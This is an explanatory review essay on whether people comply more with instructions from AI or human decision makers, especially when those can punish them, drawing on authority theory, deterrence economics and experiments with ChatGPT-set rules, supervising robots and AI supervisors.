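# How people respond when an AI or a human controls their punishment

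## Authority, compliance and what counts as sub-optimal

Software now gives people instructions at work, on the road and in their dealings with the state, and some of it can also fine them, pause their accounts or cut their pay. Economists, psychologists and robotics researchers have begun to study whether people comply more when whoever gives an instruction also controls their punishment, whether they respond differently to a machine than to a human, and whether they comply when they would do better to refuse.

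Suppose a warehouse picker who earns a bonus for speed is ordered to walk the long way round the loading bay, which will cost her about £4 of bonus by the end of the shift. The order comes from either her shift manager or the scheduling software, in the same words on the same handheld screen, and the sender may or may not be able to dock her pay if she takes the short cut. The research question is how her choice differs across these four situations and whether it is sensible in each.

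### Formal and real authority

The shift manager's title gives them the right to give orders, but it doesn't determine whether anything happens to a picker who ignores them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and they often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

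In their model, information drives the two apart. A boss and a subordinate must choose among projects that look identical beforehand. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and learning costs each of them effort. A boss who knows the payoffs picks her own favourite. A boss who doesn't know them might pick a disaster, so she approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests. Her expected payoff is

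E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (her cost of learning)

where B is the profit from her favourite project and α is the fraction of B she can expect from his. Real authority sits in the middle term. With probability (1 − E)·e the subordinate's choice goes through, although the boss could overrule him at any time. Suppose she informs herself about one decision in five and he about three in five. He then gets his way 48% of the time and she gets hers 20% of the time (in the remaining cases neither knows enough and nothing happens). An overloaded or hurried boss loses control while the organisation chart stays exactly as it was.

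This applies quite directly to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. If warehouse software suggests deductions from pickers' pay, and a manager with two hundred of them to clear by Friday signs them all, then in practice the software controls the pickers' pay. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the distinction between formal and real authority to people supervising a robot, who may have the right to use an off switch but lack the information needed to use it well.

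Robotics researchers use "formal authority" and "real authority" more narrowly. In Saunderson and Nejat's *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), a robot's formal authority was its role as an authority figure or a peer, and its real authority was its control of monetary rewards and penalties. This narrower use follows from Saunderson's explanation, in the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, that real authority concerns "the control of decisions". Decisions about money are one common case. The narrower sense leaves out the kind of real authority in Aghion and Tirole's basic model, which involves no punishment. The subordinate there draws a constant wage, and real authority comes entirely from knowing more. The narrower sense is still more useful for a question about punishment, so real authority will mean effective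 power over what happens to a person, above all over their punishment or reward. A sanction will mean a penalty for not complying, such as a fine, a lost bonus, a forced pause or dismissal.

The best-known experiments on obedience involved no sanctions. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), an experimenter in a grey technician's coat ordered 40 men to give another man electric shocks for wrong answers, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the victim was an accomplice, but few of the men suspected it. Twenty-six went up to 450 volts. The men kept their $4.50 whatever they did, and Milgram stressed that the experimenter had "no special powers to enforce his commands" and that no punishment would follow a refusal. In the terms above, the experimenter had formal authority but no real authority. Refusing may still have been unpleasant. *Becoming a teacher can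 reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reviews an interpretation that participants dreaded a face-to-face clash. Consistent with this, full obedience across Milgram's many variations averaged about 55% when stopping meant confronting the experimenter and about 11% when it did not. It is an open question whether text from software can produce that dread.

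Milgram attributed much of the obedience to legitimacy, the belief that someone's power is proper and ought to be obeyed. Some philosophers would say his experimenter had no authority. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, argues that a directive is authoritative only if it is backed by the threat of a sanction and issued by a personal being. Milgram's experimenter fails the first condition, and scheduling software fails the second unless software can be a person. Experimenters can measure compliance without settling that dispute, but Himma's conditions match the two things they would want to vary, which are whether there is a sanction and whether a human being is behind the order.

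### Orders, rules, advice and opinions

Milgram's participants were obeying orders, but much of the research on people and AI measures advice-taking, which is easily confused with obedience.

On a common philosophical account, obeying an order means doing what someone tells you to do "because he tells you to do it". The phrase is Robert Paul Wolff's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) takes it as a starting point. Authority to give orders is limited. A manager may decide what an employee does at work but may lack the authority to order the employee to do something dangerous or immoral.

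A rule prescribes or forbids a kind of behaviour for anyone in the relevant situation, even when nobody is present to issue it. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, treat orders as one form of rule, so rules and orders are not sharply distinct.

Advice, such as a doctor's diagnosis, gives someone a reason to believe something, whereas a directive gives them a reason to act. Someone who ignores advice breaks no rule. Conformity needs no instruction, because people drift towards what others around them think or do. *Authority Relationship From a Societal Perspective* distinguishes obedience from conformity by hierarchy, since obedience requires someone of higher status and conformity happens among peers.

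In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much of a win they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. Gächter and colleagues, by contrast, found that 55–70% of people will follow an arbitrary rule that costs them money and protects no one. The two tasks are too different to compare the numbers directly, but the results are enough to show that findings about AI advice cannot stand in for findings about AI rules. Suri, Gächter and Kube make the same point about trust in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (2026), where they argue that people can rely on an AI as a tool without accepting that it has the right to tell them how to behave.

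An AI's advice at work can become close to an order without any change to the software. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an AI that recommends how to divide tasks among staff. In one version of the office, staff can object to its recommendations, and a human manager has the final say. In another, the recommendations take effect automatically, and employees must justify any departure from them. Employees in the second office may follow a system they distrust, simply because the organisation requires it.

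Compliance is the broad term for following a rule, order or recommendation, whatever the reason. The picker might go the long way because she thinks people should follow instructions, fears for her pay, sees everyone else doing it, or worries about hitting a colleague with her trolley. These are examples of the four motives that Gächter and colleagues distinguish (respect for rules, incentives, social expectations and concern for others), and her route looks the same under each of them.

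### When compliance is sub-optimal

Compliance is sub-optimal when a person complies more or less than is best for them, given the actual consequences, including any sanctions. A pedestrian who waits for the green man at three in the morning, on an empty street with no police about, is over-complying, because crossing would leave her better off and harm nobody. A commuter who skips a £3 train fare on a line where inspectors check one journey in ten and fine offenders £100 is under-complying, because he saves £3 but faces an expected fine of £10. Refusing good advice is also under-compliance, as when a driver ignores a correct warning about a closed road and loses time, though no one fines him.

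Gächter and colleagues studied rule-following in the laboratory with a task resembling a pedestrian crossing. Participants moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line while a small sum of money shrank every second. The instructions included a rule to wait at a traffic light until it turned green, but there was no penalty for breaking it. Following the rule cost participants about 48% of their possible earnings.

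Some participants may have waited through inattention. When they first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them, 58% waited, compared with 70% without the questions. A majority therefore still waited when they understood the cost, and a person who values following rules may consider that worthwhile. "Sub-optimal" here describes only a loss of money and time, and does not establish that anyone was irrational.

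Whether compliance is sub-optimal is judged here by what the person complying gains and loses. Paying taxes leaves the taxpayer with less money but benefits other people, which is why the definition of over-compliance requires that breaking the rule would harm nobody. The picker's detour isn't over-compliance if it keeps her clear of reversing forklifts and keeps their drivers from having to swerve. Compliance can also harm others without hurting the person who complies. Milgram's participants lost nothing material by obeying, but they appeared to be harming the man in the next room. In *A multi-method exploratory study of health professional students’ experiences with compliance behaviours*, 91% of the students said they had followed an instruction from someone in authority while believing that person to be wrong. Such a student may be rationally protecting a career at a patient's expense.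 Obedience of that sort can be a graver problem than over-compliance, but it is a different one, and a measure of what people lose by complying will not detect it.

Sanctions can change which choice is best. With no sanction and no forklifts, the picker should take the short cut and keep her £4. If the sender of the order can dock her £20 and will catch her half the time, the short cut costs her £10 on average and she should walk. A rise in compliance when punishment is introduced is therefore not evidence of excessive deference, because people may just be avoiding a larger expected loss. Better evidence of over-compliance would be the picker giving up £4 to avoid an expected loss of £1, as when the sender catches her only one time in twenty. An unusually cautious person might still have reason to make that choice.

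### The comparison that would answer the question

An experiment on the picker's four situations would randomly assign people to receive instructions from a human or an AI, with or without the power to punish them, and record how many comply. The figures in this table are invented.

| Decision maker | Cannot punish | Can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% comply | 70% comply |
| AI | 50% comply | 80% comply |

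The source effect is the difference in compliance rates between the AI and the human, with everything else equal. In this example, compliance with the AI is 10 points lower than with the human when neither can punish and 10 points higher when both can. These differences average to zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly report that people treat machines and humans alike. The power to punish raises compliance with the human by 10 points and with the AI by 30, and the 20-point difference between those increases is the interaction.

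The interaction between sanctions and the source of a rule matters most, because neither factor alone answers the main question. Sanctions raise compliance, as expected, and Gächter and colleagues confirm this for rules that human experimenters set. Suri and colleagues in effect measured the source effect without sanctions, using a costly rule that nobody enforced. They found that 64.3% of participants followed it when it came from ChatGPT and 63.9% when it came from another person. But this near-zero difference may not hold once the software controls someone's pay. People might comply more because they expect a machine to detect and penalize every breach, or they might resist its penalties as illegitimate. Yasseri and colleagues review experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they took to be artificial. This hints that sanctions can change how people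 treat machines, but cooperating with a partner is quite different from obeying a superior.

The design is simple but fairly hard to carry out. The wording, the size of the fine and the chance of detection all have to match between the human and AI conditions, or the source effect will partly reflect a belief that software watches more closely. The fine also has to be moderate, because a penalty so heavy that nearly everyone complies will close any gap between the two conditions, and the resulting interaction would reflect the size of the fine more than attitudes to AI. To identify sub-optimal compliance, the experimenter needs to know the best choice in each cell, and so must set the cost of complying and the expected sanction in advance.

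## What theory predicts when someone else sets the penalty

Judging that a person complied too much requires a benchmark for the right amount of compliance, and the usual one comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more by doing so than by spending their time and resources on something else. In this theory, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

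### The deterrence condition

Call the cost of following a rule c, the size of the sanction f and the probability of the sanction p. Breaking the rule saves c for certain and costs f with probability p, so it is worth c − p·f on average. Someone who cares only about average earnings therefore complies when

p·f ≥ c

Suppose that following a rule costs $1.20 and the fine for breaking it is $2. Compliance pays only when the chance of the fine is 60% or more, since 60% of $2 is $1.20. If the chance is 30%, the expected fine is 60 cents, so complying costs 60 cents more on average than breaking the rule. Complying anyway is over-compliance, as long as breaking the rule harms nobody. If the chance is 90%, the expected fine is $1.80, so breaking the rule costs 60 cents more on average than complying, and refusing to comply is under-compliance.

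The details of the sanction can change this threshold substantially. If the decision maker also takes back the $1.20 that the rule-breaker saved, getting caught costs $3.20 and the threshold drops to 37.5%. Sanctions other than fines have to be converted into money, as Becker did for each punishment. He counted the cost of a prison term as the offender's lost earnings plus the value of the lost freedom, so the cost was higher for people who could have earned more outside. By the same reasoning, pausing a courier's account for an hour is a heavier sanction on a busy Friday evening than on a quiet Tuesday morning.

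Attitudes to risk matter too. Becker's formula for the expected utility of an offence is

p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence and U converts income into utility. Take a participant who will end up with $2 if she breaks the rule and gets away with it, 80 cents if she complies, and nothing if she has to pay the fine. If she cares only about the average, her threshold is 60%, as before. If she is very risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of her earnings, she should comply once the chance of a fine reaches about 37%. But even she should break the rule at 30%. An experimenter looking for over-compliance should therefore choose odds well below the threshold, because at 50% caution alone could explain why people comply.

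People's attitudes to risk also affect how they respond to the mix of likelihood and severity. A £20 fine with a 6% chance and a £1.25 fine with a 96% chance both cost £1.20 on average, but a risk-averse person fears the rare large fine more. Becker noted a widespread view that the probability of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of punishment, which in his theory implies that they like risk. An employer who replaces a supervisor's occasional inspections with software that logs every breach may be swapping rare large penalties for frequent small ones, which could change compliance even if the average penalty stayed the same.

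The condition does not depend on who imposes the sanction. Becker acknowledged in a footnote that p and f might depend on which judge, jury and prosecutor an offender got, but their identity matters only because it changes the odds or the punishment. If an AI replaces a human and p and f stay the same, a purely self-interested person makes the same choice as before.

Such a person would also never follow a costly rule that nobody enforces, yet most participants in the experiment by Suri and colleagues did. The condition is therefore more reliable for working out which choice is profitable than for predicting what people will do.

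### When people have to guess the odds

A warehouse picker rarely knows p or f. Her manager may overlook a shortcut on a good day, and the software may dock her pay under rules no one has told her. When the manager or the software has this kind of discretion, she has to act on her beliefs about the odds and the penalty, which can be wrong.

Even people who are indifferent to risk may then comply too much or too little, as Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed. One of their examples is a railway company whose sparks can set fire to neighbouring fields. The company chooses a level of risk, x, without knowing where a court will draw the line. L(x) is the expected harm, which the company must pay for if the court finds it liable, and F(x) is the chance that the court will do so. At the level of risk that is best for society as a whole, running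 slightly more risk changes the company's expected profit by

[1 − F(x)]·L′(x) − F′(x)·L(x)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with x. The company might escape liability, so it bears only part of any extra harm, and [1 − F(x)]·L′(x) measures the resulting temptation to run more risk. But extra risk also makes it likelier that the company will have to pay for all the harm it causes, and F′(x)·L(x) measures the resulting pressure towards caution. If the pressure is stronger than the temptation, the company over-complies.

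A fixed fine can have the same effect. Suppose the picker's employer deducts £10 for an "excessive" break but never says how long that is. Each minute of break beyond ten is worth 50p to her. If she believes each extra minute raises the chance of a deduction by eight percentage points, it costs her 80p on average, so she goes back to work after ten minutes even if the real limit is fifteen. If she believes it raises the chance by three points, it costs her 30p on average, and she may well stay past the limit.

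The key factor in this example is how steeply the risk rises with the size of the breach. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) calls enforcement "targeted" when it is more likely to follow larger departures from the law, and argues that legal or factual uncertainty harms firms under such enforcement. Software that flags the longest breaks first would fit that description. Calfee and Craswell point out that the traditional deterrence formula still works for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to take the short cut. Experiments with such choices are therefore easier to interpret.

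People who can see the fine but not the odds of being caught may try to infer the odds from the fine. A heavy fine could mean that the decision maker takes the offence seriously and checks often, or relies on the fine to save the expense of checking. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) tested which inference people make, using 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. If caught, they lost those points and paid a sanction of 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. Another member chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, and higher chances cost more. The potential taker saw the sanction but not the chance of detection, and could earn 2,000 points by guessing it correctly.

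In some groups a participant chose the sanction, and in others the computer drew it at random. When a participant chose it, higher sanctions came with more detection, but the potential takers' guesses about detection barely changed, on average, with the size of the sanction. About 34% of them expected more detection when sanctions were higher and 33% expected less, which roughly cancelled out. The rest had flat or irregular expectations.

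Higher sanctions reduced taking, as the deterrence condition implies. For a purely selfish taker, taking stops being profitable at a 94% chance of detection with the smallest sanction and at 44% with the largest. Friehe and colleagues did not study AI, and a random draw is a poor model of a system that decides whom to punish. But their results suggest that people who know only the size of a fine will differ widely in their beliefs about the chance of detection.

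Such beliefs matter when comparing a human with an AI. If obeying costs $1.20 and the fine is $2, someone who believes that the software catches 90% of breaches and the manager 30% should obey the software and ignore the manager. If everyone believed this, the source effect would be as large as possible, but respect for machines would have nothing to do with it. Experimenters can avoid the problem by announcing the odds of being caught, or they can measure beliefs directly, as Friehe and colleagues did.

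### Reasons to comply other than the penalty

Gächter and colleagues' CRISP framework treats conformity (C) as a function of four motives: respect for rules (R), incentives (I), social expectations (S) and social preferences (P), such as concern for others. The deterrence condition deals only with incentives. Respect for rules means following a rule regardless of what others do or think. Social expectations are beliefs about how many people follow the rule and how many disapprove of breaking it.

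To separate respect for the rule from expectations, Gächter and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow it in each of five scenarios, ranging from hardly anyone else following it to nearly everyone doing so. About 23% chose to follow it in all five, which is a rough minimum for the share of people who respect the rule for its own sake. Average compliance rose from 36% when the fewest others followed the rule to 60% when the most did.

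They also ran an experiment with sanctions. Breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and in two versions participants also had a 10% or 90% chance of losing everything they had earned in the task. Waiting for the light cost roughly half of what they could earn, so a self-interested person would wait only if the chance of losing everything was above about 50%.

| What happened if participants broke the rule | Share who complied |
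|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% |
| The charity lost $1 | 61% |
| The charity lost $1, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| The charity lost $1, with a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% |

Most participants complied in the 10% version and more than a fifth broke the rule in the 90% version, although both choices lost them money on average. Compliance in the 10% version is not strictly over-compliance, because breaking the rule would have deprived a charity of a donation. But the donation probably explains only a small part of that compliance, since 55% complied when neither a donation nor a fine was at stake.

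CRISP lists the motives without specifying how they combine, so it makes no single prediction about replacing a human with an AI. If the AI has the same powers as the human, incentives stay the same. Respect for rules might change if people care who made the rule, but need not if they respect the rule itself. Social expectations could weaken if people think others feel free to ignore a machine. Social preferences could also weaken, since an employee might obey a human manager to keep him out of trouble with his own boss, but would have no such reason to obey software. Suri and colleagues predicted in advance that people would comply less with ChatGPT than with a human, partly because earlier experiments had found less fairness and cooperation when AI was involved.

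The psychologist Tom Tyler's account of why people obey the law centres on legitimacy. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025) summarises his view that people are most likely to comply when they think an authority has the right to act on behalf of a group. This belief can sustain compliance even without rewards or punishments. It comes from fair procedures, meaning that the authority is not corrupt, makes its decisions openly and lets people put their side of the story.

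On this account, people will comply with an AI that has a manager's powers as much as they would with a manager only if they think it equally entitled to use them. A robot that controls people's money, as in Saunderson and Nejat's experiments, has real authority whether or not anyone considers it legitimate. The account could predict either more or less compliance with an AI than with a manager. Software may seem free of favouritism, but a warehouse picker can't easily explain to it that a pallet was blocking the aisle. The software might well seem more legitimate than the manager if workers could quickly appeal its decisions to a person and the manager refused to discuss his.

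Alam and Rai's own experiments cast doubt on how much fair procedures matter. In one, 528 participants read about a man who protested in a park with a megaphone. The police imposed a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service. Half the participants read that he was protesting against government corruption, and half that he was protesting against laws banning animal cruelty. Those who read the corruption version rated the police as less legitimate (3.15 against 4.50 on a seven-point scale) and said they would be less willing to obey them in future (4.78 against 5.49). Another experiment varied both the cause and the authority's reputation for fair procedures, and found that only moral agreement with the punished act predicted willingness to obey the law.

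These answers concern an imaginary police force, so they are weaker evidence than actual behaviour. They also question only where legitimacy comes from, not its link to obedience. If the finding carries over to AI, people may care more about what a system punishes than about how it reaches its decisions. An AI that docked a worker's pay for helping an injured colleague would then lose legitimacy, just as a manager would.

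The deterrence and legitimacy accounts differ most when sanctions are weak. Under a heavy fine, doubts about the decision maker's legitimacy will affect the behaviour only of people willing to pay for defiance. Gächter and colleagues found a few such people, about 6%, who broke the rule in every scenario even with a 90% chance of losing all their earnings. With a small fine or none, legitimacy can affect behaviour more, so a source effect that comes from legitimacy should be larger.

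### What would count as deference

Someone who simply maximises their earnings, and who believes that an AI and a human will punish alike, complies equally with both. Equal compliance, however high, is therefore not evidence of deference. If 95% of people obey both the software and the manager when there is a 90% chance of a $2 fine, self-interest could explain all of it. Evidence of deference has to come from people who comply even when following the rule costs more than the expected fine, p·f.

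Whether people defer depends on how likely they think a fine is, but their material loss depends on how likely it actually is. The table shows what compliance means in each case when following the rule costs $1.20 and the fine is $2.

| | True chance of a fine is 30% | True chance of a fine is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person believes it is 30% | Loses 60 cents, and fear of the fine does not explain why | Gains 60 cents, but fear of the fine does not explain why |
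| Person believes it is 90% | Loses 60 cents because of a mistaken belief | Gains 60 cents by avoiding a likely fine |

A picker who complies because she wrongly thinks the software catches everyone is over-complying, but she isn't deferring to it. Publishing the true detection rate would probably change her behaviour, but it wouldn't affect a picker who already knows the odds of being caught are low and obeys anyway.

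People who comply despite knowing that punishment is unlikely may not be responding to the decision maker's power to punish, because many people follow rules when there is no sanction at all. The relevant test compares compliance under no sanction with compliance under a sanction too small to make complying profitable. In the experiment by Gächter and colleagues, adding a 10% chance of losing all earnings raised compliance only from 61% to 62%. This is some evidence against the idea that the mere presence of a punisher makes people submissive. But the experimenters announced the odds and the software applied them mechanically, which is quite unlike facing a boss or an AI with discretion over one's pay.

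### Whether following a costly rule is a mistake

One objection is that a person who gives up $1.20 to follow a rule may have got exactly what they wanted. Becker himself counted "psychic" as well as monetary income, and the model in Friehe and colleagues includes a moral cost of taking the charity's money. If m is the amount that a person would pay to avoid breaking the rule, the deterrence condition becomes

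p·f + m ≥ c

With a 30% chance of a $2 fine, complying makes sense for anyone whose m is at least 60 cents, so it seems wrong to call their choice sub-optimal.

The extra term also makes deference harder to test for. People whose m lies between 60 cents and $1.20 would break an unenforced rule but comply once there is a 30% chance of the fine. Neither the fine nor their dislike of rule-breaking is enough to make them comply, but the two together are. Compliance may therefore rise after a small fine is introduced even if people are not especially submissive to whoever holds the power.

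This objection can account for any result, because some value of m would make complying worthwhile however much people give up. To be informative, m has to come from evidence other than the compliance it is supposed to explain. Suri and colleagues asked participants what people should do in situations like the experiment, and those who thought people should follow the rule were more likely to have followed it themselves. But participants answered after making their choice, so some answers may have been rationalisations. Another check is whether people still comply once they have worked out the cost, as most did in the traffic-light task.

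It is therefore best to report two results separately. The material standard measures how much money and time people lost, given the true cost, odds and fine, and it requires no theory of their motives. The all-things-considered standard also takes into account whether the choice served the person's own values, and its result will usually be less certain. Suppose 1,000 workers each follow a rule that costs them $1.20, when breaking it carries a 30% chance of a $2 fine. They lose an expected $600 in total compared with breaking it. If 700 would do the same again after seeing the odds, perhaps only 300 chose badly by their own values. An employer deciding whether to keep the rule should look at the $600, while someone worried that the workers are too deferential should also look at the 300.

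## Experiments in which the AI or human cannot punish

Experiments in which people can refuse without being punished provide a baseline for measuring how much a penalty increases compliance. In one experiment, people complied equally with an AI and a human, but in several others they complied less with the AI, sometimes much less.

### A costly rule from ChatGPT

The closest match between an AI and a human comes from Suri and colleagues, who recruited 977 Americans in December 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button, and she kept whatever was left. The screen also showed a minus sign, which turned into a plus sign after 12 seconds. The rule was to press the button after the sign changed, but participants weren't told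 when that would happen. Someone who pressed immediately kept $2, and someone who waited for the plus sign kept 80 cents at most, so following the rule cost at least $1.20.

Pressing early saved no time, because participants had to wait out the remaining seconds anyway. Before starting, they had to work out what they would earn by pressing at two different moments and confirm who had chosen the rule. The instructions told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen it and the other 490 that another Prolific user had, and were otherwise identical. Both statements were true only in a limited sense, because the researchers had worded the rule themselves and then asked Prolific users and ChatGPT whether they would impose it. About 28% of 291 users said they would, as did ChatGPT in 45 of 100 separate chats.

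Compliance was 64.3% with ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% with the human's, a gap that could easily be chance (p = .951). Because that result doesn't show that there is no difference, Suri and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They set the limit at 6.7 percentage points, a related experiment's upper estimate of how far compliance moves when experimenters signal what they hope participants will do. The 90% confidence interval for the effect of naming ChatGPT ran from about five points below zero to five above, which is within the limit. The data therefore rule out a large effect in this task, but not one of three or four points.

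Following the rule cost participants less than $1.20 on average, because their bonus depended on only one of four parts of the study, picked at random. If each part was equally likely, the average cost was 30 cents. Many people might give up 30 cents to avoid feeling like a rule-breaker but refuse to give up the warehouse picker's £4. Breaking the rule harmed nobody, so by the material standard everyone who followed it was over-complying, but not by much. If 64% of people comply without a fine, an experiment that adds one can find an increase of at most 36 percentage points.

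Some participants may have feared a penalty even though there wasn't one. The instructions said that they could press the button at any time and keep the remaining coins, but didn't explicitly say that rule-breakers would go unpunished. Researchers on Prolific can reject a participant's work, so some participants might have waited for the plus sign to be safe. This fear would have raised compliance in both groups, so it casts more doubt on the 64% compliance rate than on the comparison between the groups.

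Participants felt closer to the human rule setter, a fellow Prolific user, than to ChatGPT. They rated closeness by sliding two circles together on a scale from 1 to 11, and averaged 5.7 for the Prolific user and 3.9 for ChatGPT. Suri and colleagues had predicted that closeness would raise compliance, but it made no clear difference in the coins task. Among participants with ChatGPT's rule, 66.8% of those who felt relatively close to ChatGPT complied, compared with 61.7% of those who felt distant, a gap that chance could explain. Closeness did predict answers to a later question, in which participants chose whether to follow the rule if various shares of other people followed it or disapproved of breaking it. Each extra point of closeness went with about two percentage points more compliance.

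This leaves room for a small effect of the rule's source. ChatGPT scored nearly two points lower on closeness, which would imply roughly four percentage points less compliance in those later choices. Participants with ChatGPT's rule were about three percentage points less compliant in them, and the gap disappeared when the analysis controlled for closeness. This pattern is only suggestive, because the gap is too small to distinguish from chance in this sample and participants rated closeness after making their choices. Attitudes to AI and trust in its decisions did not predict who followed ChatGPT's rule.

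It is less clear whose authority participants were accepting. Neither a stranger on Prolific nor ChatGPT has any standing to give them orders, but the researchers designed the task, presented the rule and paid the participants. In a related experiment, Suri and other colleagues found that compliance hardly changed when they attributed the rule to the experimenter, a political ally, a political opponent or an anonymous stranger. People may respect a rule whoever makes it, or they may have treated every version as the researchers' rule. If they did the latter, the 64.3% is weak evidence about ChatGPT as an authority. Participants had at least noticed the rule's stated source. When asked whether they had experienced the rule as coming from a real person, they averaged 3.4 out of 5 when it came from a Prolific user and 2.5 when it came from ChatGPT.

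### Robots that told people to keep working

Participants in the coins task read an instruction once, and nobody argued with them. Robotics researchers have also tested a robot that is in the room and presses people to continue. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes an experiment at the University of Manitoba in Canada in which participants renamed computer files, a task the researchers had made as boring as they could. The experimenter was either a person in a lab coat or Jim, a small, child-like Nao robot sitting on a desk. Whenever a participant objected, the experimenter urged them to continue. The session ended after 80 minutes or after five objections. With the human experimenter, 86% of participants continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot.

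Neither the robot nor the human experimenter could punish participants. The researchers told them twice that they could quit at any time, adding "you are in control". The experimenters therefore had almost no formal authority, but when a toy-sized robot urged participants to continue, nearly half still did more than an hour of work they wanted to stop.

The 46% obedience rate probably reflects some obedience to humans as well as to the robot. The researchers had said they were helping the engineering department test a highly advanced AI, so some participants may have carried on to avoid spoiling the test for the people running it. The Manitoba researchers also noticed that participants could shift the authority role from the robot to a person, and that some took an unusual request to mean that the robot was malfunctioning. But if participants had cared only about the humans behind the experiment,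 they would have obeyed the robot as often as they obeyed the experimenter in the lab coat, and they obeyed it far less often.

Part of the gap may come from how badly the robot talked, since pauses and repetition make any experimenter, human or robot, easier to refuse. A hidden operator chose the robot's words and movements, and the researchers warned participants that it needed "thinking time", which it showed by blinking a light on its chest. Its replies were also less varied than the human's.

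A Polish experiment with a similar task found a smaller gap. SWPS University reports that Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) had participants change the extensions of computer files under the supervision of a person or of Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. If participants stopped for more than ten seconds, the supervisor verbally encouraged them. Obedience was 75% with the human and 63% with the robot.

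The pace of work differed more than obedience did. Participants took an average of 23 seconds per file under the human and 82 seconds under the robot, and changed 355 files under the human and 224 under the robot. The time per file more than tripled while output fell by only 37%, so a few very slow workers probably pulled the average up. Even the 37% drop is larger than the drop in obedience. People who don't want to defy a supervisor openly can slow down instead, and an experiment that counts only those who quit will miss this. For example, a warehouse picker could take the route she was ordered to take but walk slowly, and a manager or software with no power over her pay could do little about it. A supervisor who could dock pay for slow work might get a different result, so the Polish figures are a poor guide to workplaces where software measures output and sets pay by it.

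### Instructions to do something wrong

In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total. People were consistently less willing to carry out unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The result held in the fourth experiment, which used financial incentives. Age and a general tendency to comply without dissent affected how people responded.

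The word "supervisor" implies some power, because a real supervisor can usually affect an employee's pay, shifts or prospects. Participants may have had that in mind even when nothing in an experiment could hurt them. They may also have thought a human supervisor was more likely than an AI to hold a grudge. If so, part of the gap between responses to human and AI supervisors reflects participants' guesses about punishment.

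Lanz and colleagues favour a different explanation based on perceived mind, which is how far people think a supervisor has thoughts and intentions of its own. In their first experiment, differences in perceived mind helped to account for the gap. They then varied perceived mind directly, once between two AI supervisors and once between two human ones. Comparing two AIs is useful because it separates the effect of perceived mind from the effect of being a machine. If perceived mind matters, people's resistance to unethical instructions from AI could weaken as AI systems seem more like they have minds.

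In these experiments, complying less with the machine was better for everyone except perhaps the supervisor. The results are therefore a poor measure of over-compliance, but they show that the source of an objectionable instruction can affect whether people comply.

People also differ in how readily they take orders from AI. *When Humans Obey AI* describes the Obedience to Artificial Intelligence Scale, a questionnaire that measures this difference. Its ten items cover whether someone regards AI as a legitimate authority and whether they defer to it. Six studies with 972 people tested the scale. In the last study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o played the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-rolling task. Those who scored higher on the scale behaved more dishonestly.

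Participants who follow an instruction to cheat may not be obeying, because in most die-rolling experiments people earn more by lying about their roll. They may simply want the money and welcome the excuse. The developers allow for a similar motive by proposing two routes to obedience, one through submission and one through a wish to dominate and exploit. They found that high scorers had more of the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). The coins task doesn't have this problem, because following its rule meant earning less. The correlation also can't show whether a human experimenter would have got more or less cheating, because all the participants heard from a chatbot.

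### Advice from a robot that was guessing

People may follow a machine because they think it knows better, even if it has no authority over them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never learned which answers were right.

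The robot disagreed with participants at random half the time, whether or not they were correct. In the first of two experiments, with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. They acted against their original judgement about whether to kill in 61.9% of the disagreements. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, little better than chance. It would have fallen to about 46% if they had changed right and wrong answers equally often, but they were more likely to change wrong ones.

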